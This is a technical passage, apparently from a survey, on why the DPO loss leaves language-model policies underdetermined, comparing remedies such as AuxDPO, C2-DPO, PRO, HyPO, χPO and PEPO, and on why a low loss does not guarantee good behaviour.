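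The paper's example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. βθ would have to be 1 to match the comparisons of y₁ with y₃, −½ to match those of y₁ with y₂, and −2 to match those of y₂ with y₃, so no value of θ matches all three.

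The paper assumes a large β, but the effect is easier to see with β = 1. The table assumes unlimited labels. Its second column gives the shares of comparisons between y₁ and y₂, y₁ and y₃, and y₂ and y₃.

| Method | Shares of comparisons | Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | Equal | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.54, 0.16, 0.30 | 1.87 |
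| RLHF with the true reward | Any | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

When most comparisons are between y₁ and y₃, DPO makes the best response, y₂, the least likely and lowers the expected reward. RLHF avoids this because an accurate reward model can learn all three rewards even though the policy cannot express them. But the reward model has to be more flexible than the policy, because if the reward model could express only rewards of the form (t, −t, 0), it would learn the same distorted rewards as DPO and lead to the same policy.

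The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. The margin becomes

β h(y_w) − β h(y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l).

The new numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. To keep them from absorbing everything, AuxDPO requires that

Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. To a first approximation, adding such a δ to the reward does not change how RLHF would move the policy.

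In the example, the constraint makes δ(y₁) and δ(y₂) equal and leaves δ(y₃) free. AuxDPO then fits all three comparisons exactly at βθ = −½, regardless of their shares. With β = 1, this gives the policy (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) and an expected reward of 2.20. RLHF does better because the approximation behind AuxDPO is accurate only for large β. With β = 10, the two methods give similar values of θ, −0.050 for AuxDPO and −0.053 for RLHF.

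AuxDPO corrects for uneven sampling but does not replace missing comparisons. If labellers compared only y₁ with y₃, ordinary DPO would give βθ = 1, which is the wrong direction. AuxDPO could fit the same data with any θ, because δ(y₃) could make up the difference. The added δ terms remove a false constraint but leave more of the policy undetermined.

The constraint is also hard to apply to a large model. If the model has more trainable parameters than there are training responses, and the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint on the training data, so AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation therefore replaces the exact constraint with a penalty on each batch and keeps δ from shrinking to zero.

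In the reported experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, after AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either. Training on preference pairs built from MMLU-Pro itself gave 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. In tests with 20 seeds per setting, AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as expected if limited flexibility causes DPO's weaker results. The language-model experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants but not with RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO matches the method it is designed to imitate.

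## Which changes to the loss or the data remove the freedom?

Developers can remove the freedom that the DPO loss leaves only by adding information about responses that labellers never compared. This information can come from the preferred responses in the data, the reference policy, a reward model or new comparisons. The resulting policies differ a lot depending on the source, as an example from Asadi and colleagues shows.

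Suppose the reference policy gives y_w a probability of 0.02 and y_l a probability of 0.01, which leaves 0.97 for all unseen responses. With β = 1 and a soft label of 10/11, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is log 10. The reference already makes y_w twice as likely as y_l, so the trained policy must make it 20 times as likely. Any policy that gives y_w a probability of 20a, y_l a probability of a, and the unseen responses a total of 1 − 21a reaches the lowest loss, 0.305. With N possible responses, the policy has N − 2 free dimensions, one for a and N − 3 for how the unseen responses share their total. IPO changes the best margin and AuxDPO adds more unknowns, so neither determines a.

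### Raising the probability of preferred responses

One simple remedy adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses:

L_DPO(π) − λ · average of log π(y_w|x).

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) lists this method as DPO+SFT. In the example, raising a makes y_w more likely without changing the DPO loss, so the supervised term pushes a to its maximum of 1/21. With a small λ, the best policy is (0.952, 0.048, 0). With a hard label, the combined loss has a single limiting minimiser, (1, 0, 0).

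The supervised loss therefore removes all the freedom here, but it selects a policy that only repeats training responses and gives no probability to equally good paraphrases of y_w. A network trained for one epoch stays far from this policy, and its shared parameters usually raise the probability of paraphrases along with that of y_w. The probability of the paraphrases then depends on the training path again.

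DPO-Positive, which Pal and others proposed in 2024, penalises a policy only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, the penalty goes inside the logistic function. With a weight λ, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( βh(y_w) − βh(y_l) − λ max(0, −h(y_w)) ).

Adding the penalty does not make the minimiser unique. With a hard label, the policy (0.001, 0, 0.999) is still a limiting minimiser, although it makes y_w 20 times less likely than under the reference. The penalty for this policy is finite, about 3λ, so a small enough π(y_l) outweighs it. With a soft label, there is still only one equation for two probabilities.

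DPO-Positive changes the training path, even though it leaves the same policies at the lowest loss. While y_w is below its reference probability, the gradient term that raises its log-probability has weight β + λ instead of β. In the earlier example of coupled gradients, g_w had length 1 and its inner product with g_l was 1.2, so a DPO step lowered the log-probability of y_w by 0.2C. With λ = β, the step raises it by (2 − 1.2)C = 0.8C. The penalty can therefore prevent likelihood displacement during training.

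### A second equation for each pair

Asadi and colleagues add the missing equation explicitly. Their method, C2-DPO, requires that

φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x)),

where φ is a function that always increases or always decreases. They prove that with soft labels the preferred response then ends above its reference probability and the dispreferred one below. The soft label requires the ratio of y_w to y_l to rise. If y_l did not fall, y_w would have to rise, and the two sides of the constraint could no longer be equal.

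They propose two versions:

- With φ(z) = log z, the product of the two probabilities stays the same. In the example, 20a² = 0.0002, so the pair gets about (0.063, 0.003).
- With φ(z) = z, the sum stays the same. The pair gets about (0.029, 0.001), and the unseen responses keep their total of 0.97.

In training, the constraint becomes a penalty. For the logarithmic version, the penalty is λ(h(y_w) + h(y_l))², which is large when both responses lose a lot of probability.

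The published training loss combines this penalty with hard labels, which gives the two versions very different minimisers. Under the logarithmic version, raising h(y_w) and lowering h(y_l) by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged and reduces the DPO loss, so the minimiser gives the unseen responses no probability. The version that keeps the sum fixed leads to (0.03, 0, 0.97) instead. Asadi and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early with hard labels, which avoids the first outcome.

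Claude compared the answers of Zephyr-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, with those of a DPO model on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic version did better than the version with a fixed sum. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, it also beat DPO, DPO-Positive and two methods that set separate targets for the implicit rewards of y_w and y_l. With GPT-J on TL;DR, the logarithmic version's advantage over DPO appeared at higher sampling temperatures.

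Either version of C2-DPO determines both probabilities in the pair. The other N − 2 responses can still share the remaining probability in any way, which leaves N − 3 free dimensions.

### Completing the regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the freedom to a part of the DPO loss that does not depend on the labels. Let p be the probability that y₁ beats y₂, and m the margin of y₁ over y₂. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the population loss for this pair equals

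−(p − ½)m + ½[ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ].

The first term rewards the policy for agreeing with people's preferences. Averaged over all pairs, it pushes each response's log-probability up or down separately, in proportion to the response's score s(y), which is the probability that y beats a randomly drawn response, minus ½.

The second term is a regulariser. It is smallest at m = 0, where the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same under the policy as under the reference. If the term covers all pairs of responses, it is smallest only when the policy equals the reference. DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, so it constrains only the ratios within those pairs.

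Because the regulariser needs no labels, one can extend it to responses that nobody judged. Guo and colleagues estimate the preference term from the data, but average the regulariser over a distribution μ that gives every response a positive probability. They weight the regulariser by α. Their Theorem 3.2 states that an optimal policy, if one exists, satisfies

α E[ σ(βh(y) − βh(y′)) − ½ ] = ( μ̂(y)/μ(y) ) ŝ(y)

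for every response y. The average runs over responses y′ drawn from μ, μ̂(y) is the share of y in the dataset, and ŝ(y) is its score in the dataset.

For an unseen response, μ̂(y) is zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side always increases with h(y), so only one value of h(y) can satisfy the equation, and all unseen responses must share it. Corollary 3.3 therefore states that

- π(y)/π_ref(y) equals a constant C for every unseen response and for every seen response with a score of zero,
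- the ratio is above C for responses with a positive score,
- the ratio is below C for responses with a negative score.

The complete regulariser removes all the freedom, but it requires a sum over every possible response. Sampling extra responses would be slow, since generating text typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on it. The samples would also cover only finitely many responses, so the freedom could return.

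PRO, the practical method, avoids the sum by treating all unseen responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Guo and colleagues prove that this gives each labelled response the same probability as the complete regulariser would, and gives the unseen responses the same total probability.

For preference pairs, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with extra pseudo-labels that tie every labelled response with the hyper response. A tie counts as half a win in each direction, so Ford's condition holds and a finite minimum exists even with a single hard label. The margin at that minimum depends on η, the share of μ that falls on labelled responses. With β = 1, setting η to about 0.85 makes the odds of y_w against y_l ten times their reference value. The policy is then about (0.061, 0.003, 0.936). Gradient descent with separate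 logits would also reach this policy from the reference.

The hyper response fixes only the total probability of the unseen responses. Suppose these are C and D, with reference probabilities 0.57 and 0.40. The complete regulariser gives them 0.550 and 0.386, but PRO has the same loss if they get 0.001 and 0.935. With k labelled responses, N − k − 1 dimensions remain free. For a single pair this is N − 3, the same as with C2-DPO.

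Guo and colleagues consider this much less serious than the freedom in DPO. They argue that the fixed total probability of unseen responses stops any one of them from growing indefinitely, and that nearly all of them start with extremely low probabilities. But the fixed total offers little protection when responses are long, because the labelled responses then have so little probability that the unseen total is practically one before and after training. The probability of one harmful unseen answer could rise from one in a billion to nearly one, while those of other unseen answers fall, without changing PRO's loss.

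PRO still helps with long responses because it constrains each labelled response individually. When responses are long, the hyper response has an implicit reward of about zero, so the loss compares the implicit rewards of y_w and y_l with zero as well as with each other. If both rewards fall by the same amount, DPO's loss stays the same but PRO's changes.

In the experiments, PRO raised the probability of preferred responses. With Pythia-6.9B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, the DPO model's answers became much longer during training and its win rate fell, while the PRO model's answer length and win rate stayed close to their first measurements. The table shows results for a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback, using the best β for each method.

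| Test | Before preference training | DPO | PRO with preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 4.3% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval | 2.4 | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| ARC | 51.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

PRO also works with separate "good" and "bad" labels for single responses. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good examples, the settings that had worked on the full data gave a win rate of 5.6%. Increasing α to 17.5, which made the loss hold the model closer to the reference, raised the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% they had reached with the full data.

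### A KL penalty on the policy's own responses

Song and colleagues add the KL penalty from RLHF directly to the DPO loss. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

HyPO estimates the penalty from the current policy's own responses, as PPO does. This requires no labels or reward model, but generating the responses slows training.

The exact penalty also determines how the total probability of unseen responses is divided among them, because the KL divergence is lowest when they keep their reference proportions. In the example, as λ approaches zero, HyPO selects the DPO minimiser with the lowest KL divergence from the reference, which is about (0.022, 0.001, 0.976), leaving no dimensions free. With a hard label, HyPO would set the probability of y_l to zero and multiply all the other probabilities by the same factor.

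The direction of the KL divergence affects the result. Fisch and colleagues add the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) to DPO. With a very small weight, this penalty would select (0.029, 0.001, 0.970). This policy matches the one from C2-DPO with a fixed sum, except that the unseen responses also keep their reference proportions.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR with three seeds and had GPT-4 judge the summaries:

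| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved both measures, but its policies were still far from the reference. A KL divergence of 27.1 means that a typical response from the trained model is more than 500 billion times as likely under that model as under the reference. When training continued for five epochs, the KL divergence grew less with HyPO than with DPO. HyPO's win rates remained below those published for PPO in a similar setting.

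With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO reduced the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. Both methods trained only the last four layers.

### New comparisons and reward models

The remedies so far only add assumptions, but new comparisons can add information about what people prefer. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs during training, and people or a model label them. Each new pair removes at most one free dimension, so the total hardly changes. But the pairs come from responses that the policy has made likely, and errors in those responses do the most damage. A bad response with a probability of 10% has a 57% chance of appearing among eight samples. At a probability of 0.1%, the chance is only 0.8%, so rare failures can go unnoticed.

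The source of the labels also matters. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) study a form of iterative DPO that first fits a preference model to the original data. The policy then generates several responses per prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. They point out that a preference model cannot contain more information than its training data, so its labels add no new human judgements.

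Zhang and colleagues found that iterative DPO did better than ordinary DPO in experiments with two Pythia models, although both methods started from the same preference data. The separate preference model estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards and was better at judging newly generated responses. They attribute iterative DPO's advantage partly to this better preference model and partly to training on the policy's own responses.

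DP3O uses the preference model's probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs. It performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. Soft labels on the same pairs leave the same dimensions free, so the result suggests that more accurate margins can bring much of the benefit without making the policy unique.

Fisch and colleagues use a reward model more directly. Their distillation loss is

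( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh(y₁) + βh(y₂) )²,

averaged over pairs of responses that need no human labels. Each term sets a finite target for the margin, equal to the difference between the two rewards. Their Theorem 1 states that if the pairs cover all responses, the reference gives every response a positive probability and the rewards are finite, the minimiser is exactly the RLHF optimum for that reward function. It does not require people's preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

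How much freedom remains depends on which responses are compared. In their experiments, Fisch and colleagues reused the preference pairs, which fixes the margins but leaves the group masses free. A developer could instead generate more responses and compare each with one already in the data, which would add it to the existing response's group. The new responses' target probabilities would then depend on the reward model, including any errors it makes on responses unlike its training data.

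To allow for such errors, a pessimistic version of the method uses several reward models. From the optimal policies for these models, it selects the one closest to the reference, measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π). The researchers tested this on TL;DR, using preference data that favoured long or short summaries to different degrees. A separate reward model supplied the labels and scored the results.

When the longer summary was preferred in at most half the comparisons, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, generally did best. Ordinary DPO with the KL penalty added did no better than the distillation methods, so in this experiment information from the reward models helped more than staying near the reference. The experiment covered only one dataset and one kind of bias.

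### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If ρ(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO uses β log ρ(y) as the implicit reward, and χPO uses

β( ρ(y) + log ρ(y) ).

χPO's change to the loss corresponds to adding a χ² divergence to the KL penalty in RLHF. The χ² divergence depends on the average of ρ, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, while the KL divergence depends on the average of log ρ. Adding it therefore penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. Suppose one response keeps its reference probability and another has a reward 10β higher. DPO makes the second response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference, while χPO makes it about 8.8 times as likely.

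χPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. For a single prompt, the relevant measure for a policy π* is

C* = Σ_y π*(y)² / π_data(y),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If π_data gives three responses probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, C* is about 2 for a policy that always gives the first response and 50 for one that always gives the third. χPO's shortfall compared with π* is at most proportional to √(C*/N), where N is now the number of preference pairs. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst value of C* for any policy, even a policy that nobody would want.

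The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset. It also requires the policy class to contain the optimum of the regularised objective, and β to be chosen using C*. If C* is unknown, the bound contains (C*)² instead of C*.

χPO does not make the minimiser unique for a finite dataset. In the example, y_w and y_l can have probabilities of about (0.02, 0.0022) or (0.0002, 0.00001). The margin under χPO is log 10 in both cases, although the pair's total probability is about 100 times as high in the first. The guarantee excludes bad minimisers only when there are enough data for the size of the policy class. If the policy can be any distribution, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. With 10^94 possible responses, even billions of pairs would be far too few.

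*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* avoids the need to know π_data by training an ensemble. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each, with a slightly modified DPO loss. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to

min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x) exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

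where ζ_ℓ(x) puts the members' implicit rewards on a common scale. A response becomes likely only if every member makes it likely.

Suppose two members give y_w, y_l and two unseen responses the probabilities (0.60, 0.05, 0.30, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30), and ignore the scale factors. Taking the minimum for each response gives 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.80, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07. The total probability of the unseen responses falls from 35% to 13%. If both members had preferred the same unseen response, taking the minimum would not have helped. PEPO's members start from the same model and differ only in their adapters and data, so they may well share errors, as reward-model ensembles do.

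PEPO's theorem also gives a bound that depends on C*, and it doesn't require knowing π_data. It applies when the policy has a separate parameter for every response, and it limits the differences between implicit rewards. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, even faster than χPO's. At 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,500 ensemble members for a single prompt with 10^94 possible responses, but two or three worked best in the experiments.

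Those results were nevertheless good. On AlpacaEval 2, the table shows how often each trained model beat its own starting model, at the best epoch for each method:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The training data were UltraFeedback responses from many other models, so the assumption behind χPO's guarantee did not hold. PEPO produces an ensemble instead of a single model, which is a practical drawback. Exact sampling from the ensemble takes more attempts when its members disagree, so the main experiments approximated it by combining the members token by token.

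### Why a unique policy need not be a good one

Each remedy that settles how much probability the unseen responses get makes an implicit assumption about how good they are. In the example, set the reward of y_l to 0 and that of y_w to log 10, or 2.30. For each policy, one can then ask what common reward the unseen responses would need for it to be the RLHF optimum:

| Remedy | y_w | y_l | All unseen responses | Implied reward of unseen responses |
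|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss, very small weight | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 | −∞ |
| C2-DPO, fixed product | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.934 | 1.11 |
| PRO, η ≈ 0.85 | 0.061 | 0.003 | 0.936 | 1.15 |
| C2-DPO, fixed sum | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.970 | 1.95 |
| HyPO, very small weight | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.976 | 2.19 |

All five policies have the same DPO loss. The supervised loss treats unseen responses as infinitely bad, PRO places them halfway between y_l and y_w, and HyPO treats them as almost as good as y_w. The RLHF optimum gives y_w a probability of 17% if unseen responses are as bad as y_l, but only 2% if they are as good as y_w. No labeller has judged these responses, so the data don't determine which assumption is right.

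Most of these methods use the reference policy to determine the probabilities that the DPO loss leaves free. This is a reasonable default after good supervised fine-tuning, but it prevents the policy from learning that some unseen responses are better than the reference suggests. Asadi and colleagues observe that the best final models usually raise the probability of some unseen responses, and that making the preferred response more likely does not always help.

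Responses that appear in the data can also cause problems if labellers judged them only once or twice. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible responses in which a poor response appears in very few comparisons. Even if its reward is 1 lower than the other response's, it has a 27% chance of winning a single comparison. They prove that in this case DPO, IPO and χPO (for β up to ⅓) have at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose expected reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, where rewards run from 0 to 1. This does not contradict χPO's guarantee, which applies only when the reference policy generated the data, because here it did not.

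In a second case, the reference policy is already the best available, but a good response loses a comparison by chance. DPO, DPO+SFT and, for small enough β, χPO then make the policy worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least about 10%. Adding a supervised loss does not help because it trains on the response that the mistaken label marks as preferred.

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO made models refuse fewer harmful requests. A method that kept unseen responses at their reference proportions might have prevented most of this fall in refusals. But for most prompts the labellers chose between two refusals, and those pairs would not have taught the model to refuse more often than it already did. That would have required comparisons between refusals and harmful answers.

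## What does a low DPO loss tell us about how a model will behave?

A developer who watches the DPO loss fall might infer that the model is now aligned with what people want. This inference can fail for three separate reasons:

- The loss may not determine the policy, so a model can fit every label and still give most of its probability to responses nobody judged.
- The labels may not capture what people want.
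- The model may not generalise to new prompts.

Only the first of these problems is non-identifiability. Poor labels and poor generalisation would remain even if the loss had exactly one minimiser, and they also affect RLHF.

Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of two groups' survey answers and found that all five of their training paths amplified the imbalance on questions the data covered. The effect was stronger when training ended with DPO than when it ended with GRPO. The DPO loss favours this amplification. At β = 0.1, if 70% of labels prefer the majority answer, the loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of that answer by about 4,800. Lowering the loss would therefore not make the model reflect both groups in proportion.

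An experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, comes close to isolating non-identifiability. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The dispreferred response listed the points in an order that was not such a cycle, so the labels were exactly right. The implicit reward generalised, ranking the correct response higher in all training pairs and 99.3% of test pairs. Yet the model never generated a correct cycle, even for the graphs in its training data.

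For each training graph, the preference pair did not fix the total probability of its two responses, and training did not raise the correct response's probability enough for it to appear. But this could also happen if the loss had a unique minimiser. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can put every correct response ahead of every incorrect one by δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so correct responses with a total initial probability of 10^−20 would still almost never appear.

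### Does a low loss make the preferred response more likely?

The loss measures change relative to the reference, so it can fall while the dispreferred response in a pair remains the more likely one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out how low the loss has to go. Let

c = log( π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ),

which is positive if the reference favours the dispreferred response. The trained policy makes y_w at least as likely as y_l exactly when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.644 for c = 1, 0.313 for c = 10 and 0.007 for c = 50. Long responses can easily differ by that much in log-probability.

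Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data and tracked the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. At the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of them. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margins of pairs already ranked correctly. They also tested public models on the AlpacaFarm validation data. Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B each gave the preferred response the higher probability in 42% of pairs. After a correction for length, the figures were 54% and 53%. Without the correction, perfect optimisation would have given about 99% for a moderate value of β.

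These figures sound worse than they are. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. The model will also almost never produce either of the two long texts being compared, so which of them it ranks higher reveals little about what it does produce. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. But their result does show that a low average loss does not prove the model would choose the preferred response in each training pair.

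### Win rates that rise and then fall

In the main experiments of their 2024 overoptimization paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training metrics predict the quality of what a model writes. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, then trained them for one epoch with the DPO, IPO or SLiC-HF loss, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts with the summaries in the dataset.

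Quality rose at first and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. At low β, most of the 6.9B runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, and the win rate then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch was only about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The smallest models declined soonest. IPO kept the models closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

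The win rates roughly followed a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

R = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a hump but not this particular formula. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and each configuration had only one seed, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. The hump itself is more credible because it appeared with all three losses, and again when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on the Anthropic dialogues.

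Preference accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, had almost no relation to win rate for DPO and SLiC-HF. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict win rate any better. This is partly to be expected, because changing β changes the scale of the loss. But rescaling cannot make a positive margin negative, so it does not explain why accuracy failed to predict win rate.

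Chen and colleagues avoided both this problem and the problem of new prompts by following a single DPO run and measuring win rates on 500 responses to training prompts. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the test loss, and a failure to generalise to new prompts cannot explain a decline on training prompts. The decline could still plausibly come from non-identifiability, but it could also come from a difference between what the GPT-4 judge and the original labellers valued.

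Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. The loss weights responses by how often they appear in the dataset, whereas the win rate weights them by how often the model produces them. In the earlier example of displacement, the loss fell as the probabilities of y_w, y_l and all other responses combined went from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.02, 0.78). If the true rewards are 0.693 for y_w, 0 for y_l and −2 for the others, the win rate against the starting policy falls from 50% to 28% under the Bradley-Terry model. Sampling new pairs from the current policy would correct the weighting, but Zhang and Ranganath show that even then a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate.

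Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments to the fact that the loss does not determine a unique policy. The win rates alone cannot establish this. They also tested how well length predicted the log-ratio in the models' own summaries, and found that it explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. This suggests that a model can generalize from labelled responses to unseen ones through a simple feature such as length, as it did through the single shared weight in the earlier example. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent the decline.

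Later work on other methods has found the same pattern. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes performance curves that rise and then fall as common among methods that train directly on preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeated the TL;DR test with a reward model as the judge. At β = 0.01, every earlier method tested except χPO still over-optimised. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, reached its highest win rate, about 92%, at the setting with the largest KL divergence. Whether distance from the reference is harmful therefore depends on which responses gain probability.

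The Pythia models are small by current standards, and the decline was milder in the larger ones. It may be milder still in much larger models, but these experiments do not test that.

### How implicit rewards treat rewordings

We would naturally hope that training treats an unseen response like a labelled response with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses expressing agreement and four dispreferred ones expressing disagreement, then trained four small language models on them. They also trained conventional reward models from the same starting models and data.

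The conventional reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked every original pair correctly. When Razin and colleagues reworded the responses, the conventional reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training the models to agree had therefore raised the probability of the reworded disagreements relative to that of the reworded agreements. Results varied little across the four models and three seeds, so repeating the run would not have exposed the error.

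The two kinds of reward model differ in how a training step spreads to other responses. A conventional reward model applies a linear function to a response's hidden embedding. If only that function changes, a step on one pair changes the reward of another response y in proportion to

h_y · (h_w − h_l),

where h_y, h_w and h_l are the embeddings of the three responses. A rewording of the preferred response usually has a similar embedding, so its reward rises as well. The implicit reward also depends on the individual tokens. Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" are both likely first words. Raising the probability of "Yes" then takes probability away from "Sure", even though the two mean the same. Razin and colleagues derived this effect with the embeddings held fixed, but it also appeared in their experiments, which trained the whole network.

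Implicit rewards did not always generalise worse. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback, averaged over six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Conventional reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

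The implicit rewards' advantage on mathematics and code counts against a general claim that DPO extrapolates badly. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, conventional reward models and implicit rewards did equally well on held-out problems, but on a different set of mathematics pairs the conventional models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. A low loss would not have revealed this difference, even if measured on held-out pairs from the same source.

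### How developers choose a DPO model

Some recent open recipes use DPO as one of several training stages. For the *Olmo 3* (2025) models, the developers ran DPO for one epoch between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose among the resulting checkpoints with a suite of evaluations. They also inspected the models' behaviour by hand in "vibe-tests". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends the same order of stages for deployed web agents. It argues that DPO should establish taste and safety first, because reinforcement learning might otherwise sacrifice politeness or a guardrail for a higher completion rate.

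Other developers skip DPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that starts directly from the supervised checkpoints and uses only rewards that a program can verify. This works when every prompt has a checkable answer, but a program can rarely check whether a response has the right tone or enough tact.

The Olmo 3 developers chose by evaluation, which agrees with Zhang and Ranganath's advice to select checkpoints by metrics other than the loss. Evaluations supply some of the information that the preference pairs lack, but only about the behaviour they measure. The selected checkpoint's score also tends to overstate its quality. If a developer compares 20 equally good checkpoints whose win rates have independent standard errors of 3 points, the best score will be almost 6 points too high on average. Testing the chosen model on fresh prompts removes this bias.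 If reinforcement learning follows, the developer has to test again because the training changes the model.

The settings of earlier training stages also matter. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* reports that lowering the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning from 2 × 10^−5 to 5 × 10^−6 for Llama 3, and to 10^−6 for Mistral, moderately improved the fine-tuned models. After DPO with unchanged settings, the improvement was much larger.

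### What evidence should accompany a low loss?

A claim about a model's behaviour should start with responses sampled from the model, both on prompts typical of its intended use and on prompts chosen to provoke failures. In the refusal experiment described earlier, sampling showed that training on preferred refusals had made refusals less common. Sampling is weaker evidence about rare behaviour. If 3,000 independent samples contain no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 samples with no harmful response.

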